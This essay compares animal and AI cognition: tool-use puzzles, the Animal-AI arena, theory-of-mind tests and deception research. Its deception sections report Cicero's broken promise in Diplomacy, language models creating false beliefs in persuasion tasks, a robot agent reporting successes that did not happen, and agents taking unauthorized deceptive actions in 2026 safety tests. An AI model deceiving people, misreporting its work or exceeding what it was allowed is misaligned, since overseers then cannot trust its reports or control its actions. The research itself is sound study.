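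In 1984 Robert Epstein and colleagues gave a version of the banana problem to pigeons whose history they knew. They taught the birds to push a small box towards a green spot that appeared in different places. Separately, they taught the birds to climb onto a box already under a toy banana and peck the banana. They also left the birds with the banana out of reach until the birds stopped jumping and flying at it. The researchers never rewarded a bird for pushing a box towards the banana.

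In the test, the banana hung out of reach and the box was not beneath it. The pigeons looked from one to the other and at first seemed confused. Then they pushed the box towards the banana, stopped when it was underneath, climbed up and pecked the banana. Pigeons without all the relevant training failed. Those that had learned to push the box, but not towards a target, pushed it around aimlessly.

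A pause followed by a smooth solution is therefore not good evidence of insight in Köhler's sense. But the experiment does not show that the pigeons had no idea what the box was for, or that Sultan solved his problem in the same way. The pigeons combined two skills in an order no one had taught them. Epstein explained this by proposing that each step changed what the bird saw in a way that prompted the next. With the banana out of reach, the bird turned to the box and pushed it towards the banana, as it had towards the spot. Once the box was under the banana, the scene looked like the one in which the bird had learned to climb.

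Robert Cook and Catherine Fowler tested this in 2014. They first confirmed that pigeons with both skills could solve the problem quickly on their first attempt. They then gave pigeons two boxes. The pigeons had earned equal rewards for pushing each box, but they could stand on only one of them. A pigeon that pushed a box to climb on it should have chosen that one. The pigeons pushed both boxes about equally and without clear direction, which fits Epstein's explanation much better than Köhler's.

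A machine's new solution is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the machine learned in training. A reinforcement-learning agent that pushes a block under some food on its first attempt may have learned to push blocks and climb them as separate skills. Unlike Birch or Köhler, a researcher can retrain the agent without one of these skills and see whether the solution disappears. Language models are harder to interpret because their training text very probably includes descriptions of Köhler's experiment. Researchers could give either kind of system Cook and Fowler's choice between a useful box and a useless one.

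### An arena for artificial animals

The largest attempt to give machines tests of this kind is the Animal-AI environment, first released in 2019. It simulates a square arena, 40 units across, in which the agent controls a ball one unit wide that takes the place of the animal. The agent sees a pixel image from the ball's position and can move forwards or backwards and turn. Objects fall, collide and resist pushing roughly as real ones do. Researchers can add walls, transparent barriers, ramps, tunnels and movable blocks.

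Green and yellow balls serve as food. Touching a green ball also ends the trial, as does touching a red ball or a red patch of floor, both of which cost points. The agent also loses 1/T points at every time step, where T is the number of steps allowed:

final score = points collected − steps taken / T

An agent loses points as a trial goes on, so one that finds a ball of food worth one point halfway through scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and one that does nothing ends on −1. This penalty gives the agent a reason to hurry, much as hunger does for a laboratory animal. Each task has a pass mark, usually set so that the agent must collect as much food as possible.

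The Animal-AI test set has 300 tasks with three variants each, making 900, and nearly all come from experiments with animals. In one object-permanence task, the agent sees food in the middle of a red patch, and the view goes dark while the food rolls behind a wall. In a version of the trap tube, pushing one block would knock the food into a red patch, while pushing the other would free it. Other tasks are versions of Köhler's problem with ramps and boxes. *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) sorts the tasks into 12 categories, which the creators later regrouped into ten levels of roughly increasing difficulty.

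The designers also borrowed some practices from comparative psychology. Competitors in the first contest, held in 2019, could build any training arenas they liked from the same objects, but they could not see the test tasks and had to train one agent for all of them. Some simple tasks checked whether the agent could move around and recognise food.

### The 2019 competition

Sixty teams worked on their agents for four months. Most trained a neural network by reinforcement learning. For comparison, Crosby and colleagues wrote a simple program that added up the food-coloured pixels on each side of the image and steered towards the food. The table gives the percentage of tests passed in eight of the 12 categories. Its averages cover only the entries that beat this program overall.

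| Category | Simple program | Average entry | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory tasks | 56.7 | 61.0 | 75.6 |
| Choices in a Y-shaped maze | 72.5 | 76.3 | 88.4 |
| Comparing quantities | 41.1 | 40.7 | 50.0 |
| Support and gravity | 40.7 | 30.6 | 44.4 |
| Detours | 0.0 | 17.5 | 31.1 |
| Finding food by elimination | 0.0 | 14.3 | 25.9 |
| Object permanence | 0.0 | 8.0 | 25.6 |
| Tool use | 0.8 | 3.4 | 9.5 |

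The simple program passed no detour or object-permanence tasks, so an agent cannot pass those tasks just by heading for visible food. But it did about as well as the average entry at comparing quantities. More food usually fills more of the image, so the quantity tasks did not require counting.

The trained agents did worse than the simple program on support and gravity. Crosby and colleagues watched the agents and traced this to many of them not reacting to food in the top half of their view, probably because they had trained mainly with food on the ground. These agents had not got as far as the physical problem, so their scores don't measure whether they understood falling objects.

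Denys Makoviichuk built the winning agent, Trrrrr. He designed training arenas by hand, watched what went wrong and adjusted the training. He also gave the agent a small reward for moving upwards, to make it seek out ramps. This was a kind of shaping, in which the trainer rewards a useful part of the behaviour before the whole behaviour appears. But the reward caused a problem in one later test, where food had dropped into a hole and Trrrrr circled on a large ramp instead of looking for it. Like the CoinRun agents that ran to the end of the level, it kept doing something that had been useful in training but no longer was.

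### The same tasks for children

Scores this low could mean that the simulated tasks are too hard. To check, Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, turned 40 of the tasks, four from each level, into an online game for children aged 6 to 10. The children watched a two-minute video, practised as much as they wanted and played through the levels in order. Fifty-nine children finished all 40 tasks. The researchers excluded seven who did too badly on the first level, some of whom may have had technical trouble. They applied the same rule to the competition's agents, which left 52 children and 30 agents.

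The children scored an average of 61% of the available points and the agents 34%. At least six children passed every task, so none was impossible for a person using a keyboard. Another measure was the probability that a randomly picked agent would outscore a randomly picked child, counting a tie as half. This would be 50% if agents and children were equally good.

| Level | Main demand | Probability that the agent scores higher |
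|---|---|---|
| 1 | Getting food in an open arena | 35% |
| 2 | Choosing the better reward | 43% |
| 3 | Going around or over obstacles | 3% |
| 4 | Avoiding dangerous areas | 17% |
| 5 | Working out where food must be | 13% |
| 6 | Ignoring changed colours and shapes | 10% |
| 7 | Acting while the view goes dark at times | 19% |
| 8 | Tracking hidden food | 5% |
| 9 | Choosing by number, sometimes with hidden food | 14% |
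| 10 | Moving objects to reach food | 25% |

Agents and children did not differ significantly on the first two levels, but the children were significantly better on the other eight. On average, no agent reached the pass mark on levels 3, 6, 8, 9 or 10. The agents fell furthest behind the children on obstacles and hidden food. The gap was smaller on level 10, mainly because the children also did badly.

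The children had trouble with the tool tasks in level 10, two of which required the player to push a block so that it pulled food out of a red area, like pulling in a toy with a string. Voudouris and colleagues cite a 1978 study in which human infants solved real string-pulling tasks at about 42 weeks and gorillas at about 26. Children aged 6 and over presumably understand pulling, so something about the simulated version must have made it difficult. The children also fell into two loose groups, which were related more to their video game experience than to their age. A machine's low score on level 10 may therefore be weak evidence about whether it understands tools.

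The comparison was somewhat uneven. The children had twice as long for each task, because adults in a small pilot could not finish several tasks within the agents' time limit. The children could also learn from one task to the next. But the agents received their own speed as numbers, while the children had to judge it from the screen. This may be why Trrrrr and the runner-up, ironbar, beat the average child on some tasks in which the view went dark.

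### What the agents' mistakes suggest

The best agents were less reliable than their total scores suggested. In one task, the food was inside a Y-shaped fence and the agent was outside; in another, their positions were swapped. Trrrrr did well on the first and very badly on the second, though an agent that could work out detours should have coped with both. Across all 30 agents, scores also fell sharply on a simple food-finding task when the walls, floor and ceiling had unfamiliar colours.

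Two other tasks required the agent to leave one reward alone until better ones arrived, and in the second the view also went dark from time to time. Ironbar beat Trrrrr and the average child on the first task, and Trrrrr beat ironbar and the average child on the second. Together, these results suggest that each agent happened to do something that suited one layout, although either result alone might have looked like self-control.

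Both agents also ran into a transparent barrier and kept pushing towards the food visible behind it, as animals do when they fail the cylinder task. Voudouris and colleagues suggest that the agents respond to patterns of pixels rather than to objects and what one can do with them, which fits the errors with changed colours and swapped positions. But the agents may have failed at the transparent barrier because they had met too few transparent walls in training, as with the pheasants. Entrants did not have to submit details of how they trained their agents, so the researchers could not check this for the whole group.

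### Dreamer-v3

The two best agents in the competition learned without a world model. Dreamer-v3, a later system, learns one and uses the futures it predicts to improve its choice of actions, which seems useful when food rolls behind a wall. In *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023), Voudouris, Slater and colleagues trained Dreamer-v3 for 25 million steps, starting with the easiest level and adding the others one by one. They trained a standard version of PPO, a widely used method that learns without a world model, in the same way.

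Dreamer-v3 and PPO trained on one variant of each of the 300 tasks, so they had already seen a third of the final test, an advantage no competitor had. Even so, Dreamer-v3 would have come only 25th out of 64 in the competition. A hand-coded program that steered by detecting objects would have come 27th, an agent acting at random 60th, and PPO 61st. Dreamer-v3 did better than chance on levels 1, 2, 6 and 7, but not on the levels for obstacles, hidden food or tools.

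The researchers also compared each agent's odds of passing a task, meaning its probability of passing divided by its probability of failing. Averaged over the levels, children's odds were about 47 times the random agent's, compared with 22 times for Trrrrr and ironbar and 6.5 times for Dreamer-v3. The children played only the 40 selected tasks.

These results leave open whether world models help. Trrrrr and ironbar both used customised versions of PPO, which came 61st in its standard form. Trrrrr trained for 70 million steps but ironbar for only 20 million, so longer training cannot explain the whole difference. Their developers carefully designed the training arenas and adjusted the agents, which seems to have mattered more than the choice of method. Nobody has shown how Dreamer-v3 would do with equally careful preparation.

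A simpler experiment by the same team shows that the order of training can matter. The agent had to press a button to release food, as a rat presses a lever. Some agents trained on the full task from the start. Others began right in front of the button, where they were likely to hit it by accident, and later started from further away. Dreamer-v3 learned the task either way but did significantly better with the gradual training. PPO never learned to press the button without gradual training, and with it solved only a few trials, not enough to do reliably better than chance.

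Voudouris and other colleagues followed this up in 2024 with a closer study of object permanence. They compared Dreamer-v3, PPO and children on three kinds of hidden-object task and on control tasks that made similar demands without hiding anything. The controls are important because an agent can fail to find hidden food by steering badly. The learned agents had mixed results, and only the children's pattern of scores suggested that they could reliably track hidden objects.

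### Language models in the arena

In *A Little Less Conversation, A Little More Action, Please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) tested the language models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same 40 tasks in the arena, with no special training for it. At each turn, a model received an image and wrote a short script using three commands. "Go" moved it a chosen distance, "Turn" rotated it by a chosen angle, and "Think" let it describe what it saw and plan. It could also see its earlier images and scripts from the same attempt.

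Each model tried every task three times, which gave 12 attempts per level. The models had some success on the first two levels, passed occasional trials on levels 5, 6 and 8, and rarely passed anything else. No model did better than the ten best competition entries on any level, and children were ahead on every level. On levels 4, 5, 9 and 10, the models' very low scores still fell within the range of the middle half of the children.

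The models may have done badly because they had not seen how the game worked, whereas the children had watched a video. Mecattaf and colleagues therefore added a worked example with pictures and repeated the first three levels, but the example made no clear difference overall. GPT-4o improved on two levels, Claude got better on one and slightly worse on another, and Gemini stayed the same or got worse. With 12 attempts per level, a single extra pass changes a score by more than eight percentage points, so these differences are weak evidence that the example helped or hurt.

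Other handicaps were more serious. The model received only one image after each script, however much had happened while the script was running. A model that turned 180 degrees could miss food that was 90 degrees to its right. This is a particular problem for tests of object permanence, because the model would have had to move in small steps to see a ball roll behind a wall, and it could use no more than 30 scripts per attempt. Children and the competition agents could act continuously until time ran out.

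The models also had trouble steering. They often lined up almost correctly with the food, missed it and had to turn back, which used up more scripts. Because of cost, they started each task with no memory of the previous ones, while the children could improve as they played. But the models' instructions warned them about transparent walls and told them which blocks they could push, so they did not have to discover this themselves.

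The study therefore tested both whether the models understood the physical problem and whether they could steer a ball with a few written commands. Their successes on the first two levels show that steering was possible. But a detour or tool task requires more precise movements, so a model could have understood the problem and still failed. Mecattaf and colleagues suggest training models on simple navigation first, which would provide a baseline, as training crows to follow human hands did.

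No one seems to have rerun the 40 tasks with models from 2025 or 2026. All three models tested are now several generations old, so their scores do not show how well current models would do. The 900 tasks have also been public since the competition, so newer models may have been trained on descriptions of them. A useful rerun would need new layouts, more frequent images and no tight limit on scripts. Control tasks in which the food stays visible, like those in the 2024 study of object permanence, would also help.

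### Newer tests in simulated surroundings

*From Language to Action* (Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent test, in which a language-model agent controls a simulated robot in a small household. The agent can look around, move, pick things up, put them down and consult a record of earlier attempts. In one task it has to put a mug, a box and a cube on a shelf, and in another it has to swap two objects. Swapping takes some planning, since the robot can hold only one object at a time and cannot put it in an occupied place.

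The agents could complete structured tasks and sometimes changed their plans after a failure, but they also reported successes that had not happened and ignored parts of their instructions. The test measures planning more than object permanence or tool use, because the agent receives a written list of nearby objects and their positions, taken directly from the simulator, and picks up an object by naming it. It never has to notice that something has rolled out of sight or work out how to grip it. Even when an object is in another room, its position remains in the text the agent has already received.

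In its robot-control tests, Anthropic pauses the simulator while the model decides what to do, because many models would otherwise fail just by reacting too slowly, which could hide their other weaknesses. The same reasoning would favour giving a model as many images as it needs when testing whether it can follow a hidden object.

Puzzle games also provide indirect evidence. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* describes ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games with unstated rules, as a test of basic abilities such as object permanence and causality. But the overall score combines many games and abilities, so it does not isolate the cases in which a player has to remember something it can no longer see.

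## Deception and the reading of rivals

A fox that buries a vole can lose it to any rival that was watching. The fox would benefit from noticing who is watching, and sometimes from misleading them. These are separate abilities, because an animal can mislead others without any idea of what they see or think.

### Four kinds of deception

A harmless hoverfly has the yellow and black stripes of a wasp, so birds that have learned to avoid wasps leave it alone. Evolution has fixed this misleading signal, and nothing the individual fly experiences will change it. A learned trick, by contrast, is an act that an animal repeats because it once brought a reward, which happened to come from misleading someone. A dog might bark at the door, see another dog run to look, and take the other dog's bed. It may bark the next day simply because barking led to the bed.

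In the 1980s the primatologists Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten defined tactical deception as an act from an agent's normal repertoire, used in a way that misleads another to the agent's advantage. The definition leaves open how the agent came to act this way, so the dog's bark could count even if it is only a learned trick.

Deception meant to create a false belief is more demanding, because the deceiver has to treat another agent's wrong belief as a step in its own plan. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, explain that the psychologists who devised the false-belief test regarded such deception as a sign of theory of mind, the ability to track the mental states of others.

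To tell these kinds apart, a researcher can look at what makes the behaviour change:

| Kind of deception | What should change the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Signal fixed by evolution | Nothing the individual experiences |
| Learned trick | Whether the act has brought a reward before |
| Tactical deception | Whether there is someone to mislead and something to gain |
| Deception meant to create a false belief | What the other already knows or believes |

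### Foxes, drongos and jays

In 1986 the zoologist Georg Rüppell described arctic foxes that gave alarm calls near food when there was no danger. In one case a mother called, her cubs ran off, and she could eat without them. The alarm call is part of the foxes' normal repertoire and it misled the cubs to her advantage, so this was tactical deception. But she could have learned the trick by calling at a real danger and then finding the food unguarded. Rüppell only observed the foxes, so his report can't show that she meant to create a false belief. To show that, an experimenter would have to vary what the cubs knew, for example by letting them see that nothing was coming.

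The evidence on fork-tailed drongos is much better. These African birds follow meerkats and other foraging animals, and give alarm calls when a predator approaches. They also call when there is no predator, then take the food the others drop as they flee. A victim that hears the same false alarm repeatedly starts to ignore it. In 2014 Tom Flower and colleagues reported that drongos often change the call when they try to rob the same victim again, and that many of their calls copy the alarms of other species. The researchers played recordings to pied babblers, which drongos often rob. The babblers' reaction weakened when the same call was repeated, but not when the call changed.

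Drongos therefore respond to how well their deception is working. But a bird could do this simply by repeating a call that brought food and trying another when it fails, without any idea of what the babbler believes. The drongo's behaviour is flexible tactical deception, and learning from rewards may be enough to explain it.

In 2001 Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton let scrub-jays hide food either alone or in front of another jay, then let them recover it in private. Jays that had stolen from other birds re-hid in new places much of the food they had hidden in front of another jay, but far less of the food they had hidden alone. Jays that had watched others hide food but had never stolen it rarely moved their own.

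Moving the food sends no signal, so it isn't tactical deception in the usual sense, but it does leave the watcher with an outdated belief. The jays seem to have used their own experience of stealing to anticipate theft. In 2012 Elske van der Vaart and colleagues offered a simpler explanation, using a computer model in which a bird hides more food when it is stressed, and a watcher is one source of stress. The following year James Thom and Clayton tested this and found no evidence that stress made jays hide more food, although the jays still moved food that a watcher had seen them hide. This counts against the model, but other explanations without mind-reading remain possible.

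### What a rival can see

In most early experiments on whether chimpanzees understand what others see, the chimpanzees had to use helpful hints from people. These experiments produced little convincing evidence. In 2000, Brian Hare and his colleagues had chimpanzees compete for food instead. A dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee faced each other across a room containing food. A dominant chimpanzee normally takes any food that both can reach. In the critical condition, a barrier hid one piece from the dominant but not from the subordinate.

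The subordinates got more of the hidden food, but they lost this advantage when the barrier was transparent and the dominant could see both pieces. The experimenters sometimes gave the subordinates a slight head start, so that they had to choose before seeing where the dominant went.

Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002), in *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, ran eight experiments to replicate the result and test other explanations. Subordinate chimpanzees again got more hidden than visible food, but this may be because the dominant chimpanzee takes the food it can see and leaves the rest. Which piece the subordinate approaches first is a more informative measure, and on this measure the replication did not support the original interpretation. In 2007 Juliane Bräuer and colleagues found a preference for the hidden food when the pieces were further apart, and argued that the competition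 in the failed replication had been too weak.

Other versions varied what the dominant chimpanzee had seen earlier. Open University's *Chimpanzees’ understanding of false belief* describes a 2001 experiment in which the dominant saw someone hide the food, did not see it hidden, or saw it hidden but did not see someone move it afterward. Subordinates took account of whether the dominant had seen where the food ended up. But in 2008 Juliane Kaminski and colleagues found that chimpanzees responded to what a competitor knew but not to what it falsely believed, while six-year-old children responded to both.

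In all these experiments a rival's gaze could have served as a cue. In 2016 Thomas Bugnyar and colleagues removed that cue in an experiment with ravens. When another raven could see them through a window, the birds hid food more quickly and were less likely to return to it. They then learned to look through a peephole into the next room. For the test, the researchers covered the window and played raven sounds from a loudspeaker in the next room, which held no other raven. The birds hid their food as they had in front of a visible rival when the peephole was open, but behaved as if no one could see them when it was closed.

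### The behaviour-reading objection

The psychologist Daniel Povinelli and his colleagues have long argued that experiments like these cannot show that animals think about minds. The argument has five steps:

1. An animal cannot observe what a rival sees or believes. It can observe where the rival is, which way it is facing and what is in between.
2. An animal that attributes seeing must therefore start from these observable facts. It concludes that the rival sees the food, and from this predicts what the rival will do.
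3. Another animal could go straight from the observable facts to the prediction, using a rule such as "a dominant takes food that it has faced with nothing in the way".
4. In a food competition, both animals would make the same choices.
5. The choices therefore give no reason to think that an animal attributes seeing.

One reply, raised earlier with Morgan's canon, is that crediting an animal with a single idea about seeing is simpler than crediting it with a long list of rules. This argument is reasonable, but evolution and learning may well give an animal many rules.

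A better reply challenges the fourth step by finding a case in which the two animals would behave differently. The peephole experiment comes close. The ravens had not lost food to a rival looking through a peephole, so they would have needed to extend a rule about windows to peepholes. They could have linked the two from their own experience of looking through the hole. But a critic can answer that the ravens had learned only that an open peephole works like an open window.

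In 2019, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues tested great apes with a barrier that looked opaque from a distance. Some apes had learned at close range that it was opaque, while others had learned that they could see through it. The apes then watched a film in which someone moved an object while another person was behind the barrier. Those that had learned the barrier was opaque tended to look towards the place where the person behind it would wrongly expect the object to be. Both groups saw the same film, so the person's behaviour could not explain the difference. But an ape might have learned that the barrier blocks a direct line to an object, and applied a rule about such lines to the person.

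Povinelli has since become less hopeful that any experiment of this kind could succeed. He argues that these experiments share a structural flaw, which he calls the Asymmetric Dependency Problem. An animal has to represent behaviour in order to reason about minds, but it can represent behaviour without reasoning about minds. He also offers a seven-step method for finding this flaw in a given experiment.

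If no possible behaviour could count against the objection, it applies to people as well as to ravens and chimpanzees, because we also have only observable evidence of what other people think. But the objection does show that success on one task is weak evidence of mind-reading. A rule that works with new barriers, rivals and peepholes may let an animal do much of what it could do by attributing sight to its rivals. For an animal trying to keep its food, how widely the rule applies matters more than whether it includes the concept of seeing.

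### The food competition for machines

Aru and Vicente (2018), in *What deep learning can tell us about higher cognitive functions like mindreading?*, noted that food competitions are easy to adapt for artificial agents because the agent has a clear goal. Labash, Aru and colleagues (2019), in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, adapted one to a grid containing a subordinate, a dominant and one piece of food. Only the subordinate learned. It earned 1,000 points for eating food the dominant could not see, and lost 1,000 for eating food in the dominant's view. It also lost 0.1 points per time step, and a trial lasted at most 100 steps.

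Suppose the subordinate puts the probability that the dominant can see the food at p. Ignoring the small cost of getting there, eating the food is worth:

1000(1 − p) − 1000p = 1000 − 2000p

An agent that leaves the food until time runs out loses 10 points, so it should go for the food whenever p is below about 0.505. To do well, it has to combine the positions of the dominant and the food with the direction the dominant is facing.

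After 20 million training steps, the best agent took the food in 93% of trials when the dominant could not see it, and left it alone in 99% when the dominant could. The first figure is more informative because an agent that did nothing would score 100% on the second.

The other agents had the same task but received information or chose movements in a different form. The best agent had a view centred on itself and moved relative to the direction it was facing. The agent with the worst combination of view and movement took only about a third of the food it should have. But when the researchers trained networks only to judge whether the dominant could see the food, a view like a fixed map worked better. These networks passed 90% accuracy after four rounds of training, while those with a self-centred view reached only about 83% after 20. Much of the difficulty that agents with the map view had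 on the full task therefore lay in turning information about what the dominant could see into movement, rather than in working out what it could see.

Even the best agent might have learned only that food in front of the dominant is bad. The task had no barriers like those in the chimpanzee experiments, and the dominant never competed for the food. Labash and colleagues call the agent's achievement "level 0" perspective-taking because it came after thousands of trials on the same task, whereas the chimpanzees had no training on theirs.

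*Standoff* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2024) tests whether what a network learns will transfer to an opponent with different beliefs. Two treats of different sizes go into two of five boxes, and may then change places. A wall sometimes blocks the opponent's view. The opponent is closer to the boxes and heads for the best treat it knows about, so the player should choose the best treat the opponent won't take.

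In a more complicated case, a large treat goes into one box while a wall blocks the opponent's view, and a small treat goes into another box in full view. The wall then goes up again and the treats swap places. The opponent has seen only the small treat, so it goes to the box where that treat was, which now holds the large one. The player should therefore choose the small treat, even though the opponent does not know the large one exists.

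Michelson and colleagues trained networks on sequences of events labelled with the correct box. Networks trained on every combination of beliefs were at least 97% accurate on the same kinds of trial. Other networks trained on all the trials without an opponent and those in which the opponent knew where both treats were, much like the preparation Povinelli and Derek Penn had proposed for animals. These networks did not transfer well to opponents that were ignorant or mistaken.

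The failure was not entirely about beliefs. Most networks trained on one kind of trial without an opponent also did badly on other kinds without one, although the right choice in all these trials was the larger treat. They probably had trouble following the treats through unfamiliar sequences of events. Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda later tried a system of separate modules in *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task*. As the title indicates, they aimed to use an agent's own experience to infer a rival's beliefs, which is what the ravens may have done with the peephole.

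### Feints and broken promises

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. In 2022 Meta reported that its program Cicero had played 40 games in an online league and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than once. One part of the program predicted the other players' moves and planned Cicero's. A language model then wrote messages that fitted the plan, and filters removed some that would have harmed Cicero's position, such as messages telling a player that Cicero was about to attack them.

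Meta described Cicero as largely honest, but Peter Park and colleagues later pointed to a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea and then told England that it would help defend that area. A system that matches its messages to its current plan can break a promise because the plan changes. That doesn't explain the North Sea case well, because Cicero had already agreed to the move when it made its promise to England. It is still unclear, however, whether Cicero chose the message because it would give England a false belief.

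In 2024 Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues analysed two dozen further games between Cicero and people. Cicero usually outplayed its human opponents, but more because of its choice of moves than its skill at persuasion or deception. Winning a game that rewards deception is therefore weak evidence that a program can deceive.

*Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) reports an even clearer example from a version of rock-paper-scissors in which players move around and collect resources. One opponent tries to find out which strategy a player is using and then counters it. The ideal response is to feint by approaching one resource, letting the opponent react, and then countering its reaction. The paper's language-model agent was not designed to feint, but it still earned points on average because the opponent was bad at scouting and often repeated a strategy, which the agent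 exploited.

### False beliefs in stories

Most research on theory of mind in language models has used false-belief stories. In a famous one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands that Sally didn't see the move should expect her to look in the basket. But the rule "people look for things where they last saw them" leads to the same answer, so the behaviour-reading objection also applies to these stories.

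Keller and Eisenmann review the results for language models. In one study, GPT-4 did as well as people on false-belief stories, but published versions of the stories were probably in its training text. Michal Kosinski therefore used 40 new tasks, written by an assistant who did not know his hypothesis, and found that GPT-4 did about as well as six-year-olds. Max van Duijn and colleagues used stories about what one character thinks another believes. Large models passed the original version but sometimes failed reworded ones.

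Tomer Ullman tested GPT-3.5 on familiar stories about false beliefs, with small changes that should reverse the correct answer. In one story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the character could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 often still answered that the character believed the bag contained chocolate, which suggests that it was relying on a familiar pattern rather than on what the character could see.

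But the changed story also requires knowing that a person can see through a transparent bag. When Zhiqiang Pi and colleagues stated such facts in 2025, many of the errors disappeared. Those errors came from failing to work out what the character could perceive, so they are weaker evidence about whether a model can represent a belief once it has that information. It is reasonable to excuse the models on these grounds because the researchers tested the explanation. But a rival doesn't explain what it can see, so a model that needs to be told would still do badly in a real competition.

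These studies used old models, and a few altered stories can't show how widely a failure applies. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) were more systematic in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*. They tested 17 open-weight models (ones whose parameters anyone can download) on a balanced set of 192 variants of the false-belief test.

Researchers can also examine how a model reaches its answer. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* describes a mechanism that a model uses when one character in a story can see another. The model keeps an internal marker for this relation, uses it to retrieve information about the character who is seen, and updates its representation of the observer's beliefs. This is evidence that the model tracks each character's information and does more than match the whole story to a familiar answer.

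### Making someone believe something

A deceiver has to create a belief, which may be harder than recognising one in a story. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested this by putting the model inside the story. To make Sally wrongly believe a marble is in the basket, for example, a model could let her see it there, send her out and then move it. Some tasks combined up to three goals, or required one character to have a belief about another's belief. The 600 tasks placed 120 sets of goals in each of five settings, such as a hospital and a hotel.

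For each task, the researchers also wrote a story in which the goals had already been met and asked models questions about it. The table shows how often models passed each version when the goals included a false belief. The percentages come from the published counts for 440 tasks.

| Model | Answered every question correctly | Brought about the beliefs by acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
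| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

Gemini was best at answering questions and worst at acting, so a question-and-answer test would have given a misleading ranking. Two older Claude models almost never succeeded by acting. People did significantly worse than GPT-5 and about as well as Sonnet 4.5. But the 40 participants were online workers who had passed two simple screening tasks, so their results do not show how well a skilled and motivated deceiver would do.

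The five settings also tested whether a change of wording affected success. Across all tasks, the standard deviation of success rates between settings was about one percentage point for people and nearly five for GPT-5. GPT-5 remained fairly successful, but the names of the rooms and objects should not have mattered.

The characters in these tasks did whatever the model told them and never became suspicious, which made deception much easier than it is with a real rival. The researchers also assigned the goals, so the scores do not show whether a model would choose to deceive. In safety tests during 2026, however, some agents took unauthorized deceptive actions.

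### Finding out what another wants

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) presents MindGames, a task in which a persuader tries to make a target choose one of three proposals. The persuader first has to find out what information the target has and what its preferences are. The persuader cannot lie, but it can choose which facts to reveal. The target is a simple program that accepts every fact it receives as true and chooses the proposal that best fits its preferences. It answers questions truthfully but gives no information unless asked.

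Suppose the target cares equally about safety, speed and public trust, and gives a proposal one point for improving any of them and minus one for making it worse. The persuader wants it to choose A. At first it knows only five of the nine relevant facts, and these favour C:

| What the persuader has revealed | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
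| A increases speed | 1 | 0 | 1 | A or C |
| Also, C reduces safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Also, B increases speed and trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The persuader had to reveal the first two facts and stop. It could see what the target knew and wanted in one condition, but had to ask in the other. Revealing six facts at random would succeed about 7.5% of the time, and the researchers used 10% as a generous estimate of chance.

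People succeeded in 29% of games when the information was hidden and 22% when it was visible, not a significant difference. Many never succeeded, perhaps because they found the instructions hard to follow. OpenAI's o1-preview succeeded in 78% of games with visible information but did not do reliably better than chance when it was hidden. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in its successor, o3, which succeeded in 65% of games with visible information and 6% with hidden information. When the information was hidden, o3 revealed more facts per game than people did (an average of 5.3, compared with 2.5) and asked fewer questions.

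The earlier study also changed how the game was presented. With hidden information, OpenAI's o1-preview succeeded in about 20% of games under the normal instructions, 60% after seeing an example of a perfect game, and 80% when it had to choose explicitly between asking a question and revealing a fact. Each altered version used only 20 games, but the improvement from 20% to 80% is large. A hint to ask questions did not help. The model could therefore use information about the target's mind, but it usually did not seek it without substantial guidance.

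Moore and colleagues argue that knowing what to ask is an essential part of theory of mind. That seems right, but the failure may not be specific to reasoning about minds. In the tower-building task described earlier, models from about the same time also took too few measurements, so they may have had a general tendency to act before gathering enough information. The two explanations are hard to separate without a version of MindGames in which the player has to discover a machine's settings. One variant described the target as an automated system and avoided mental language, but the player still had to learn its preferences.

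In a second experiment, people played the target and pretended to have preferences that the researchers had assigned them. With hidden information, o3 persuaded them in 51% of games, compared with 34% for human persuaders. The researchers excluded many games because the targets had not followed their assigned preferences even before the conversation began. Still, o3 persuaded people far more often than it persuaded the program. People may volunteer information or respond to rhetoric, so o3, like the drongo, could change what others did without necessarily working out what they believed. All these models are now several generations old, and neither study shows how current ones would do.

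### Outguessing an opponent

Competitive games can test how players read their rivals without any conversation. *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions* (Martin, Bhui and colleagues, 2014) reports that chimpanzees chose between options at almost exactly the rates that game theory predicts for players who guess each other's behaviour accurately. Their choices also shifted as predicted when the rewards changed. But an animal could arrive at these rates by learning from its wins and losses, without thinking about its opponent's reasoning.

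*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares each player's sequence of choices with several mathematical models to try to distinguish these possibilities. One model learns only from rewards, another predicts the opponent's moves from its past moves, and a third also considers how the player's own moves will influence the opponent. In the first game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. People and language models played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that adapted to them.

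GPT-5 earned about as much as people did, and the third model fitted both best. But in simulations of GPT-5, that model switched between working and shirking on 43% of rounds, while GPT-5 itself switched on 53%. The fit is therefore some evidence that GPT-5 considered its influence on the employer, but the model does not fully describe how GPT-5 played.

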